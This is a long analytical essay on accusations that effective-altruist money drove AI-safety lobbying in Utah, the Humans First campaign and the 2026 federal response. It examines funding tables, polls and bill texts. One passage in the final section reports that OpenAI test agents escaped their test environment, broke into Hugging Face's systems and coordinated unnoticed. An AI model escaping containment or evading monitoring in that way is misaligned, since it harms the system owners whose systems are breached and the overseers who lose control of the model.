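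Schachtel is probably right that Encode gave the money because it expected Fiefia to champion the bill. But the donation probably did not produce the bill, because few people could draft and negotiate such a detailed text in five days. An analyst from the Secure AI Project, the other group Schachtel names, had registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, so the two groups probably began work on the bill well before the donation. If so, the money mattered less than Schachtel suggests, and the groups had more influence on the text.

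Both groups openly supported the bill. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reproduces the bill's announcement, which quotes both groups and says that AI experts and child-safety groups gave "extensive input". Encode told the Washington Examiner that it had worked with Utah policymakers to "help craft smart policy", and the Secure AI Project listed HB 286 among the bills it had worked on. The announcement doesn't mention the donation, which voters would have had to find in campaign-finance records.

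### The Secure AI Project

The Secure AI Project has the closest EA tie of anyone in the Utah campaign. Its chief executive and co-founder, Nick Beckstead, worked for seven years at what is now Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest AI funder, and another senior employee, Howie Lempel, worked there for about a year. Having worked for an EA organization is the second-closest grade of tie. Beckstead's seven years are much better evidence that he shares the movement's outlook than a brief early job would be.

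The group's lobbying is also well documented. It hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, along with a local official, and two of its own staff registered as lobbyists. Schachtel presents Curtis as "Republican cover". But a group that needs votes from a Republican supermajority would hire a Republican anyway, so his hiring is little evidence of the bill's purpose.

Schachtel's description of the whole network as "Moskovitz-funded" goes further than the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors. Coefficient may well be one of them, given Beckstead's career, but that is a guess. Critics can fairly complain that a group demanding transparency from AI companies won't say who funds it.

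Schachtel is right that the two groups worked in several states at once. In Nebraska they hired the same law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. A Republican there introduced a similar bill just after they registered. In Tennessee they ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they are based in Washington and San Francisco. Using a local name for a campaign run from elsewhere is closer to astroturfing than anything they did in Utah, but it would be astroturfing only if the group concealed who ran it. The Secure AI Project said that elected officials interested in AI safety legislation also came to it, probably because voters favor such rules.

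### How much came from California

Schachtel writes that HB 286 followed California's SB 53 "almost word-for-word". *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic newsletter article that defends the bill, also says it "largely mirrors" SB 53. Both set the same revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadlines, and both required published safety plans and whistleblower protections. The article counts the resemblance in the bill's favor, because Sacks had complained that companies faced a patchwork of different state laws. HB 286 also let Utah's AI office arrange other ways to comply if equivalent or stricter federal reporting rules appeared. Neither the resemblance nor this provision fits Schachtel's claim that the network's explicit goal was a regulatory patchwork.

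The child protection plan was the main addition. Its wording suggests that the drafters adapted it from the rules on catastrophic risk. The bill requires a public safety plan to describe ten things and a child protection plan to describe seven. Each of the seven has a counterpart among the ten, often in nearly the same words. The three without a counterpart deal with weighing catastrophic risk before a release, securing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft, and managing risks from models that a company uses internally.

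The structure of HB 286 did come from a law about catastrophic risk, but its child provisions were also substantive. Breaking them carried the same fines, and a company would have had to publish summaries of its child-safety assessments before adding a new model to a large chatbot. Fiefia was open about the bill's other purpose, telling the committee that companies should explain how they would keep both children and the public safe.

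The claim that the bill served Anthropic's competitive interests is weaker. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 and could have followed a similar law in Utah at little extra cost, but so could its largest rivals, which also had to comply with SB 53. A company that wanted to use regulation against smaller competitors would be unlikely to choose a bill that required safety plans only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

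### From Encode to Moskovitz

Schachtel links Encode to Dustin Moskovitz through the Future of Life Institute. He says that the institute funds Encode, and that a donor network "anchored" by Moskovitz funds the institute. He does not say how much money either one gives.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also says that Open Philanthropy funds the institute. Even if it does, Vitalik Buterin's $665 million gift makes it unlikely that Moskovitz has been the institute's main supporter. Schachtel cites no accounts from the institute that would show Moskovitz's share, so this part of the chain is unproven.

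The Washington Examiner's report on Utah describes Encode's funding differently. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that its primary funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tax records for 2024 show $125,000 from Hopelab, which belongs to the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, run by two major Democratic donors. The report doesn't list the Future of Life Institute as a funder. Even if Schachtel's chain of funding is sound, Encode received Moskovitz's money only at two steps removed, and the chain doesn't show that he influenced its position on HB 286.

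The Washington Examiner used much the same evidence as Schachtel but described the groups as part of "the Left". Besides the grants, it cited Revanur's internship with a Democratic congresswoman and the pronouns on employees' LinkedIn pages. Its two reports on the groups' work in Republican states never mentioned effective altruism. "Left" describes Encode's known donors better than "EA" does, though "EA" fits Beckstead's career better, and neither label is a reason for or against requiring AI companies to publish safety plans.

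### The parents

Schachtel mentions that parents testified, but includes them among the people whom the network "mobilized". Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Ogden, Utah, had been campaigning since 2022, years before HB 286. Her son, Mason Edens, killed himself in November 2022, after TikTok showed him videos about suicide for 13 days. She is suing over his death and has urged legislators around the country to regulate AI companies.

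After the White House memo, DeSerio and eight other parents wrote to Utah's leaders on behalf of the advocacy group ParentsRISE!, asking them to reconsider. All nine had children who had been harmed or had died after long use of AI-driven platforms. The parents called the bill "the bare minimum" and objected that the White House had offered no legal argument or amendment.

HB 286 wouldn't have covered what happened to DeSerio's son, because its child protection plan applied to conversational chatbots and TikTok had recommended videos to him. She argued that legislators had left social media companies alone until children died, and were about to do the same with chatbots. A skeptic could fairly reply that her loss is better evidence for regulating recommendation systems. This mismatch weakens the argument for the bill, but it isn't evidence that effective altruists gave her the opinion.

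McKay, who told Axios that the memo had killed the bill, is president of the Digital Childhood Institute, a Utah organization that Schachtel doesn't mention. She asked why "an unelected bureaucrat from Silicon Valley like David Sacks" should tell Utah families how to protect their children.

Her wording gives some support to the idea of a coordinated campaign. Encode's mass text messages attacked "an unelected White House bureaucrat", and the parents' letter complained of "unelected officials in DC". Encode also said it had worked with "survivor parents" on legislation. The similar phrases may have come from shared talking points, or from a complaint that conservatives have made about Washington for decades. Allies often share talking points, and parents using a supplied phrase could still be expressing a grievance they already had.

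### Utah's quarrel with technology companies

Utah's officials were already suspicious of technology companies without prompting from an outside group. The state had sued social media companies and required them to verify users' ages. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a law aimed specifically at generative AI, requiring companies to disclose when people are interacting with it. During the 2026 session, McKell also proposed taxing targeted advertising, which provides most of Facebook's and Google's revenue.

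Aimee Winder Newton, director of Utah's Office of Families, told a panel that technology companies wouldn't negotiate "unless they're forced to". Governor Spencer Cox, another Republican, argued that states should protect children from AI. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise to leave child-safety laws alone.

This history explains why a Republican legislator would welcome help from Encode, but Utah's officials didn't all agree on HB 286. Margaret Busse, whose department oversees the state's AI office, wanted AI companies regulated, but like Cullimore she thought the state should deal with how companies deploy AI and not how they develop it.

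### What the polls measured

Schachtel says the Secure AI Project commissioned the poll that supporters used to promote the bill, but the Washington Examiner says Encode paid for it with the Secure AI Project's help. In both accounts, the most favorable poll numbers came from the bill's backers.

| People surveyed | Who paid for or released the poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah voters | Encode, with the Secure AI Project | 90 percent supported requiring safety protocols; 71 percent worried more that Utah would regulate AI too little |
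| Utah voters | Public Opinion Strategies conducted it; Deseret News doesn't name the client | More than 90 percent supported every component of HB 286 |
| Utah voters | The Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank | 80 percent said monitoring a child's AI use was mainly the parents' job; 87 percent wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses |
| Americans | The Institute for Family Studies | 90 percent wanted Congress to address chatbot harms to minors before blocking state laws |

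The first two rows may describe the same survey, since both date from January. As worded in the announcement, the question behind the 90 percent figure was about protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children". Because it combined the two purposes, the result doesn't show how many people would have supported the rules on catastrophic risk alone. This matters because Schachtel complains that child protection helped to sell those rules.

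The Sutherland poll is more useful because its sponsor wasn't campaigning for the bill. Only 3 percent of voters thought the state government had the main responsibility for monitoring children's use of AI, but 47 percent wanted heavy regulation of AI businesses. Parents can want to supervise their own children and still want companies to make safer products. The poll makes it hard to argue that Encode created Utahns' support for regulation, though it doesn't show that a majority supported HB 286.

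### Child-safety bills with other backers

Two of the best-known child-safety bills from backers outside the EA movement are stricter about children than HB 286 was. This is evidence against the view that child safety is mainly a disguise for the movement's agenda, because if it were, we would expect other backers' bills to be rare or mild.

California's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual behavior. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. The federal GUARD Act, led by Senator Josh Hawley, would stop chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots expose children to sexual content, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down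 on AI chatbots*.

| Bill | Duties about catastrophic risk | Duties about children | Prominent backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 286 (Utah) | Safety plans and incident reports | Published protection plans | Encode, Secure AI Project, parents |
| HB 438 (Utah) | None | Limits on companion chatbots' content and hourly reminders for minors | Utah's legislative leaders |
| AB 1064 (California) | None | Ban on companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm minors | Common Sense Media |
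| GUARD Act (federal) | None | Ban on chatbots for minors | Hawley, parents |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | None | Family accounts and privacy protections | Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz; OpenAI reacted favorably |

The backers of AB 1064 and the GUARD Act have weak ties to EA. Common Sense Media had supported SB 53, and Hawley had proposed a federal program to evaluate AI risks, so both had agreed with AI safety groups on some policies. The parents who wrote to senators in support of the GUARD Act included Matt and Maria Raine, whose son's story Fiefia had told in Utah. Hundreds of other people signed their letter, and some may have had closer ties to EA. But the Raines were campaigning for a bill that does not address the catastrophes that most concern EA donors.

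The parents warned senators against proposals containing only the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". They didn't name the CHATBOT Act, but it was the obvious rival, and OpenAI's approval of it may reinforce their suspicion. As evidence, that approval has the same limits as Encode's support for HB 286. It is a reason to read the bill closely, but the effect of the family accounts on children depends on how the accounts work.

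The text of HB 286 is better evidence of its purpose than its supporters' careers are. The bill required companies to report every three months on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Children don't use models that are kept inside a company, so that clause has nothing to do with protecting minors. The child protection plan would make sense even to someone who had never worried about extinction. Schachtel could have used the text to show that the bill had two purposes, without mentioning Moskovitz.

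Utah's leaders themselves separated the two purposes when they backed HB 438, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), while HB 286 was stalled. Fiefia also sponsored HB 438, and Cullimore carried it in the Senate. It would require companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they aren't talking to a human, and it would forbid content that promotes suicide or self-harm. DeSerio welcomed such measures but still wanted HB 286, because HB 438 wouldn't require the largest companies to disclose how they assess dangers to children.

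## 2026: populist conservatives and the case of Humans First

Schachtel's strongest example of effective altruists behind a conservative campaign was Humans First, a group that organizes opposition to the AI industry. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money. By April its chair was Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally on January 6, 2021, before the riot at the Capitol. The evidence for the label is stronger here than in Utah, but the label fits the group's founders much better than its conservative leaders, and it hardly fits the people at its protests.

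### Where conservative opposition came from

Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast was attacking AI years before any safety group tried to organize its audience. Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who had studied religion and science at Boston University, became its technology correspondent in 2021, according to KION. Allen's main target is transhumanism, and Bannon wrote the foreword to his 2023 book on the subject, *Dark Aeon*. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Allen calling the pursuit of AI "among the most blasphemous endeavors", because its builders want to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God".

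Allen's argument differs from the AI safety movement's. Effective altruists who worry about AI usually fear that people will lose control of it or misuse it, and they might welcome a superhuman system that reliably did what people wanted. Allen would object to that system too. He told Transformer he was never convinced that AI would ruin humanity, though he thought the warnings of the "doomers" were compelling enough to start a social movement.

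Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, is the main source for the history of Humans First and also published Woolf's article. It has an interest in how readers see the group's ties to effective altruism, but it has reported embarrassing facts about the group, including an unpaid loan.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the evangelical objection rests on the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. People who hold that belief don't always want AI to slow down. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted it to accelerate, provided this was done "responsibly". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws for a more practical reason. It would have undone a law Texas had just passed to protect children.

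Other conservatives worried about jobs. In Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), the activist Charlie Kirk predicted that AI would be a top issue in the 2028 campaign. Kirk was responding to a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so Sacks could trace his concern to a company with EA ties. But Kirk added his own partisan interpretation. He expected white-collar workers, who increasingly vote for Democrats, to lose their jobs first, while manual workers would probably be spared.

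Many populists also disliked AI because they already disliked the companies building it. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon says "we are summoning the demon" and asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will run the country. Kremer told The New York Times, in an article carried by the Miami Herald, that the "monster of social media" had inspired her to get involved. When she took over Humans First, she complained that the same billionaires had thrown Trump off their platforms and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID.

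In September 2025 these complaints dominated the discussion of AI at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the Trump-aligned right. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reprints The Verge's report on the event. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called for a holy war against AI developers. Later that day he told the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". Michael Toscano, who directs a project on technology and the family, argued that racing China would deprive Americans of a happier future for their children, and urged conservatives to learn from labor unions. Bannon said in closing that he didn't want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, and the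 crowd applauded.

Miller is an effective altruist as well as a conservative, and he discussed the speech with other members of the movement afterward. Allen had also begun talking to the Center for AI Safety by then. The conference is therefore weak evidence that the right formed its views without contact with the movement. Allen's book and his years on *War Room* are better evidence because they came before those talks.

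### From a nonpartisan group to a conservative one

By May 2025, Allen was summarizing his beliefs as "Humans First." He told Transformer that talks about turning it into an organization began that summer with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California.

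The Dossier also reports that the Future of Life Institute had a part in founding Humans First. It says Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans that January. About 90 political and civic leaders met there to produce a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO signed. Allen confirmed the New Orleans invitation to The Verge, whose article AIChief reposted. But the invitation doesn't show that the institute made him a co-founder of Humans First, and his talks with the center had started months earlier.

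Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group. Kremer led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led its liberal wing. Spitfire News reports that the group held town halls in four Florida cities in its first week. It supported a bill from Governor Ron DeSantis that would have required a parent's permission for a child to open an account with a companion chatbot.

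It also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. This is hard to reconcile with Schachtel's claim that the EA network was working to Anthropic's advantage. The pledge might have ruled out donations from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, depending on how much he put in.

Sacks attacked the group while it held a meeting of 50 to 75 people in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that he shared an article by Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play", in a post with more than 21 million views. Elon Musk called the article "troubling". Allen replied, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

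According to the Washington Examiner, Humans First announced exactly a month after the meeting that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for "an America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. The liberal wing was to become a separate organization, but the separation was still unfinished in August, and McCoy had left by then. Allen quit over the split because he wanted a nonpartisan movement. He kept campaigning on his own, and Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes him dominating a debate in September.

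In May the group organized a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, as Axios reported. This was much stricter than California's SB 53 or Utah's HB 286, which let companies choose their own safeguards. It was closer to the licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott of RAND had circulated in 2023.

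Data centers then became the group's main subject. In July it staged 142 demonstrations against them, according to *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026). In September it held a bus tour, which created difficulties for Republican candidates in close races because Trump supports the construction. Kremer is herself a member of the Republican National Committee, as *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) points out. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* shows Kylie Kremer, also of Humans First, in Utah with a cardboard cutout of the investor behind a local project.

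### The center's grants and the unpaid loan

The financial case against Humans First starts with Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety. Transformer reports a total of more than $10.5 million, and The Dossier reports more than $12 million. Open Philanthropy's own database resolves the difference: *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and its related pages list four grants. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) gives the date of the second.

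| Award date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | General support | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes | $1,433,000 |
| April 2023 | General support | $4,025,729 |
| October 2023 | Exit grant | $1,866,559 |
| Total | | $12,485,288 |

The Dossier's figure is right. Without the last grant the total is $10,618,729, so Transformer probably left that one out.

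Kremer told the Washington Examiner in May 2026 that Moskovitz hadn't given to the center for several years. She exaggerated slightly but was right in substance, since the last listed grant was then a little over two and a half years old. Open Philanthropy (2023) called it an "exit grant" that would support the center for about a year. If the center spent it on schedule, the money ran out around October 2024, some 15 months before Humans First existed.

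She also said of Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him." Nothing in the public record contradicts her. The Examiner wrote that "its early funding came from Open Philanthropy" directly after a sentence about both organizations, so a reader could easily take "its" to mean Humans First, but the grants in the database went to the center.

Humans First is still indirectly connected to EA money, because Open Philanthropy's grants had largely built the center that later had the staff and cash to start it. The center may also have kept some of that money in reserve. Whose money Humans First borrowed depends on who has supported the center since 2024, and the center didn't answer Transformer's questions.

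Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organizers, told NBC News in March that Humans First would repay the loan from individual donations. By August it had repaid nothing. Kremer said the group planned to repay the loan over the next several months, but she wouldn't tell Transformer how much it owed. The group also didn't say whether it had other funders. The loan's size and terms matter because it would effectively be a grant if the lender didn't expect repayment.

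### Who had ties to effective altruism

The people involved in Humans First have almost nothing in common, so the table shows a separate grade for each person's ties to EA rather than a single verdict on whether the group "is EA."

| Part of the group | Main evidence | Closest grade of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Founders from the center | Zhang and Agarwal worked there | Work for an EA organization, if the center counts as one |
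| Money | The center's loan | Indirect funding, if any of it came from EA donors |
| Conservative leaders | The May letter on testing frontier models | Shared policy position |
| Local protesters | Opposition to a particular data center | Usually none |

The center denies that it belongs in the first row. After Sacks's post, it wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." The center therefore doesn't identify as effective altruist, but it was under attack and had a motive to distance itself from the label. The label was fair in 2023, when the center's funding history and focus on extinction risk placed it close to the movement. Whether it was still fair in 2026 depends on the donors the center hasn't named. Jason Hausenloy, the center's policy lead, said in a personal capacity that Humans First was aligned with the center's mission, so the founders probably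 saw the group as a way to advance AI safety.

Unlike the other founders, Allen has no documented tie to effective altruism beyond agreement on some policies. At least one ordinary member of the group publicly identified as both an effective altruist and a political conservative.

Kremer told Transformer that she "didn't even know what [effective altruism] was until a couple months ago". Her career makes this believable. She led Tea Party bus tours, founded pro-Trump groups and promoted the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad. The staff and advisers who joined after the April change included people with backgrounds that are rare among effective altruists, such as Sarah Makin, a former Trump White House adviser, and Cathy Latham, who had signed a certificate stating that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

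The way Kremer got the job is better evidence for Schachtel's argument. Members of the center asked Steinhauser and others who could lead the conservative half of Humans First, and he recommended her. She says the group had separated from the center before she arrived. That may be formally correct, since the group incorporated in January, but people at the center were still looking for its conservative leader around then. They evidently wanted someone who could persuade Republicans, and they found her through an ally in AI safety. Her recruitment is good evidence of the center's strategy, though it reveals very little about what she believes.

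The protesters were even further from the movement. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, Renee Spaziani and other residents were already opposing a planned CoreWeave data center when they joined the July protest. Spaziani learned from a journalist that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people critical of both parties among more than 30 protesters, and hardly any of those interviewed knew more about Humans First than its name. In Florida, members of No Data Centers Hernando County joined the campaign because they wanted the county to replace its one-year moratorium with a permanent ban.

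Opposing a local data center isn't an effective altruist position, so most protesters don't qualify even for the weakest grade. Some effective altruists argue the other side, including Andy Masley, whom Blaze Media cites for the view that concern about AI's water use is mostly unfounded.

### The charge of astroturf

Schachtel calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement. His best evidence concerns the launch. In The Dossier, he writes that Zhang and Agarwal didn't advertise their jobs at the center, that the group's website omitted them, and that its early Instagram posts showed almost nobody except staff from EA-aligned organizations. A professional organization had started the group, and if Schachtel is right about the posts, the group's talk of "everyday people" described the members it hoped to attract.

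But astroturfing also requires concealment, and the group concealed less than Schachtel suggests. When a Spitfire reporter asked about money at the New York meeting, an organizer said that the center had incubated the group. Ornstein told NBC News the same and volunteered that there was a loan. Humans First admitted its origins within its first month, at least to reporters who asked, but it should also have put them on its website. Keeping the size of the loan secret is harder to excuse in a group that campaigns against hidden influence by AI companies.

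Schachtel also weakens his case by granting that Bannon's and Beck's skepticism might be genuine. He says the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." But any campaign looks for people who already agree with it. Allen had been making his case for years, and he had a large potential audience. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Kremer appears to have become interested in AI only recently, but she was already hostile to technology companies.

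The summer protests fit the charge least well. Humans First announced a day of protest and invited local groups to sign up, so the 142 demonstrations include an unknown number organized by local campaigns that already existed. The figure is good evidence that the anger was real, but a poor measure of the group's own membership. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for the Facebook ad that brought Spaziani in. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a consulting firm, claimed, apparently incorrectly, that the people in one protest photo were AI-generated.

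After the April change, some critics accused the group of being secretly left-wing. In June, Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?*, a Daily Wire article, that the group used Action Network, organizing software that markets itself to progressives. It is fair to ask why an "America First" group used that software, though it may have kept it from its nonpartisan days. The group had called itself nonpartisan in March and adopted "America First" in April, but Berrien reversed the order, describing its claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from "America First."

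Schachtel also alleges that the real aim is to control what AI systems may say, but little in the group's requests supports this. The signers of the May letter were concerned about models that could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. A conservative could reasonably fear that officials with the power to approve models would use that power to influence what the models say, but this objection would apply to government approval no matter who proposed it.

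### Why the left and right separated

Kremer says the original alliance failed for practical reasons. "In theory, it was a great idea," she told the Washington Examiner, but the left and right use different vocabularies and work differently. She told Transformer that members of a movement have to trust one another, which is difficult when half wanted Harris as president and half wanted Trump.

Independent evidence supports this. Before the New Jersey protest, some progressives emailed Spaziani with worries about the group's conservative connections. At the New York meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether they were concerned about mass surveillance, yet the Spitfire reporter thought Florida's chatbot bill, which the group supported, would probably require adults to prove their age with government IDs. The alliance would have faced arguments like that even without Sacks's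 comments.

Transformer wrote that criticism from the group's opponents "seems to have played a significant role" in the April change. The change came a month after Sacks's post, which is consistent with that explanation. Sacks and Andreessen also had influence with Trump, who distrusts political groups that are friendly with Democrats, so a group that hoped to persuade him had good reason to part with its Democrats. However, Transformer doesn't cite a participant who said this was the reason, and its funder would benefit from the conclusion that attacks on effective altruism do unfair damage.

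The form of the split also suggests that appearances mattered. Humans First already had separate wings for its two audiences, each with its own leader, and according to Transformer this arrangement differed little from two formally separate organizations. If each wing could already address its supporters in its own way, the split changed little except that Kremer no longer shared an organization with Harris's supporters. She might answer that sharing one with them was the practical problem.

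The two explanations can both be true. Partisan distrust probably made the alliance fragile, and Sacks's attack made it harder for the conservatives to stay. A plan to separate that predated his post would support Kremer's account, but none has become public.

The effect of the words "effective altruist" is also hard to isolate, because Schachtel's article presented the movement as both a hidden funder and a progressive cause. The April change answered only the accusation that the group was progressive and did not address the founders or the loan, yet more than 60 Trump allies still signed the group's letter a month later. Critics kept up the attack through the summer, as the title *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) indicates. By giving up its liberal wing, Humans First had lost Allen, the conservative whose objections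 to AI most clearly predated the group.

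## September to November 2026: the federal government adopts the label

Before September 2026, mainly investors, columnists and advocacy groups called supporters of AI regulation "effective altruists." The Trump administration took up the label that month, days after the heads of the largest AI companies asked for slower development. Trump's allies were accusing Anthropic's leaders of having built the effective altruism movement, but by the end of the month he had signed a safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

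### Warnings from inside the companies

The alarm began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) counts more than 1,200 agents. A week after the companies disclosed the incident, 1,300 employees of the leading American labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.

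In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic two months before his equity vested. He warned in a post that the labs were racing toward a superintelligence that could improve itself, and more than 100 million people read the post within a day, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay on the weekend of September 12, promising to rein in his company's most advanced systems. According to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), his two main reasons were that AI was getting better at improving itself and that nobody had noticed the OpenAI agents working together. He asked policymakers to make developers more transparent and to encourage outside audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, both bitter rivals of Anthropic,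 quickly endorsed the essay.

Altman is an unlikely effective altruist. Directors with EA ties helped to remove him from OpenAI in 2023, and the company's president has helped finance the super PACs that oppose AI regulation. Altman may have had commercial reasons for wanting a slowdown, unrelated to effective altruism, since a leading company can benefit when everyone slows down.

### What officials said, and about whom

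On Monday, September 14, chip stocks fell and Trump began to attack the warnings. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an article in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) quotes him alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and saying that it pleased only China. The same day, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing a hoax.

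Other officials named effective altruism, though they didn't all apply the name to the same people.

| When (2026) | Who | Words | Whom they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | "defective altruism" | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| September 14 | Trump | "a hoax" | Anyone who feared an AI takeover |
| By September 15 | Defense Department | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | The movement, with no member named |
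| By September 15 | Emil Michael, under secretary of defense | "pretty dystopian" | The movement and the push for AI safety |
| By September 15 | David Sacks, Trump adviser | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | EA-linked organizations that wanted stricter rules |
| Week of September 21 | A Trump political adviser, in a memo | "The Anthropic knot" | The movement and both Amodeis |

A forum post by Peacock (2026), *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, shows that Hegseth's remark is from February. Nolan and Forlini quote it without a date beside the September statements, which makes it easy to misdate. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and ordered his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. According to the progressive news site Common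 Dreams, he said the order barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. His complaint was about a contract, and he didn't extend the label to other supporters of AI regulation.

The X account of Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, posted the September slogan with a photo of Trump raising his fist. The same account shared the clip of him on Fox News, so the Pentagon's contribution to the campaign that month came largely from one office. But Semafor's report on the administration's memes, Gold (2026), *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes a broader strategy, with officials casting effective altruists as "the enemy".

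Michael applied the name more widely than anyone else who used it. Scribner quotes him telling Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from the same "deep-rooted ideology". Taken literally, this would cover Republican legislators who had never heard of the movement. Trump's remarks were broader still, since a conspiracy against data centers could include residents who simply don't want one nearby, but none of the remarks that Futrelle and Scribner quote mentions effective altruism.

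Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, made the same connection in an essay published in The Free Press on the day of Trump's first posts. In the excerpt that survives in a repost, Sankar (2026), *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and likens its "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. He was right that EA money had shaped the field, but Palantir sells AI software to the military, so he also had an interest in the outcome of the debate.

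On the merits, the administration argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that officials who treat American technological primacy as a matter of national security can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. This is a serious objection to a pause that only American companies observe, whether or not any effective altruist has asked for one. It is a much weaker objection to audits, which needn't slow anyone down by much.

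### How well the label fits Anthropic

The memo in the last row of the table was the most detailed attempt to connect the movement to a company. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo circulated in the White House in late September and that its writer was an outside political adviser to Trump. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". The memo listed Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network.

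Some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare, but the charge about families is misleading, because the movement has spent more on global health than on AI, and malaria nets protect families. The adviser may really have been objecting that most of those families live abroad. The memo also discussed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not tie any of these directly to Dario Amodei.

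Neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela telling Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and note that Dario has denied in interviews that he is a member. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at Anthropic since its early days, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". All three had reason to distance themselves from an unpopular label, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

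Anthropic does have substantial ties to effective altruism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's early money came from EA donors, including Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz.

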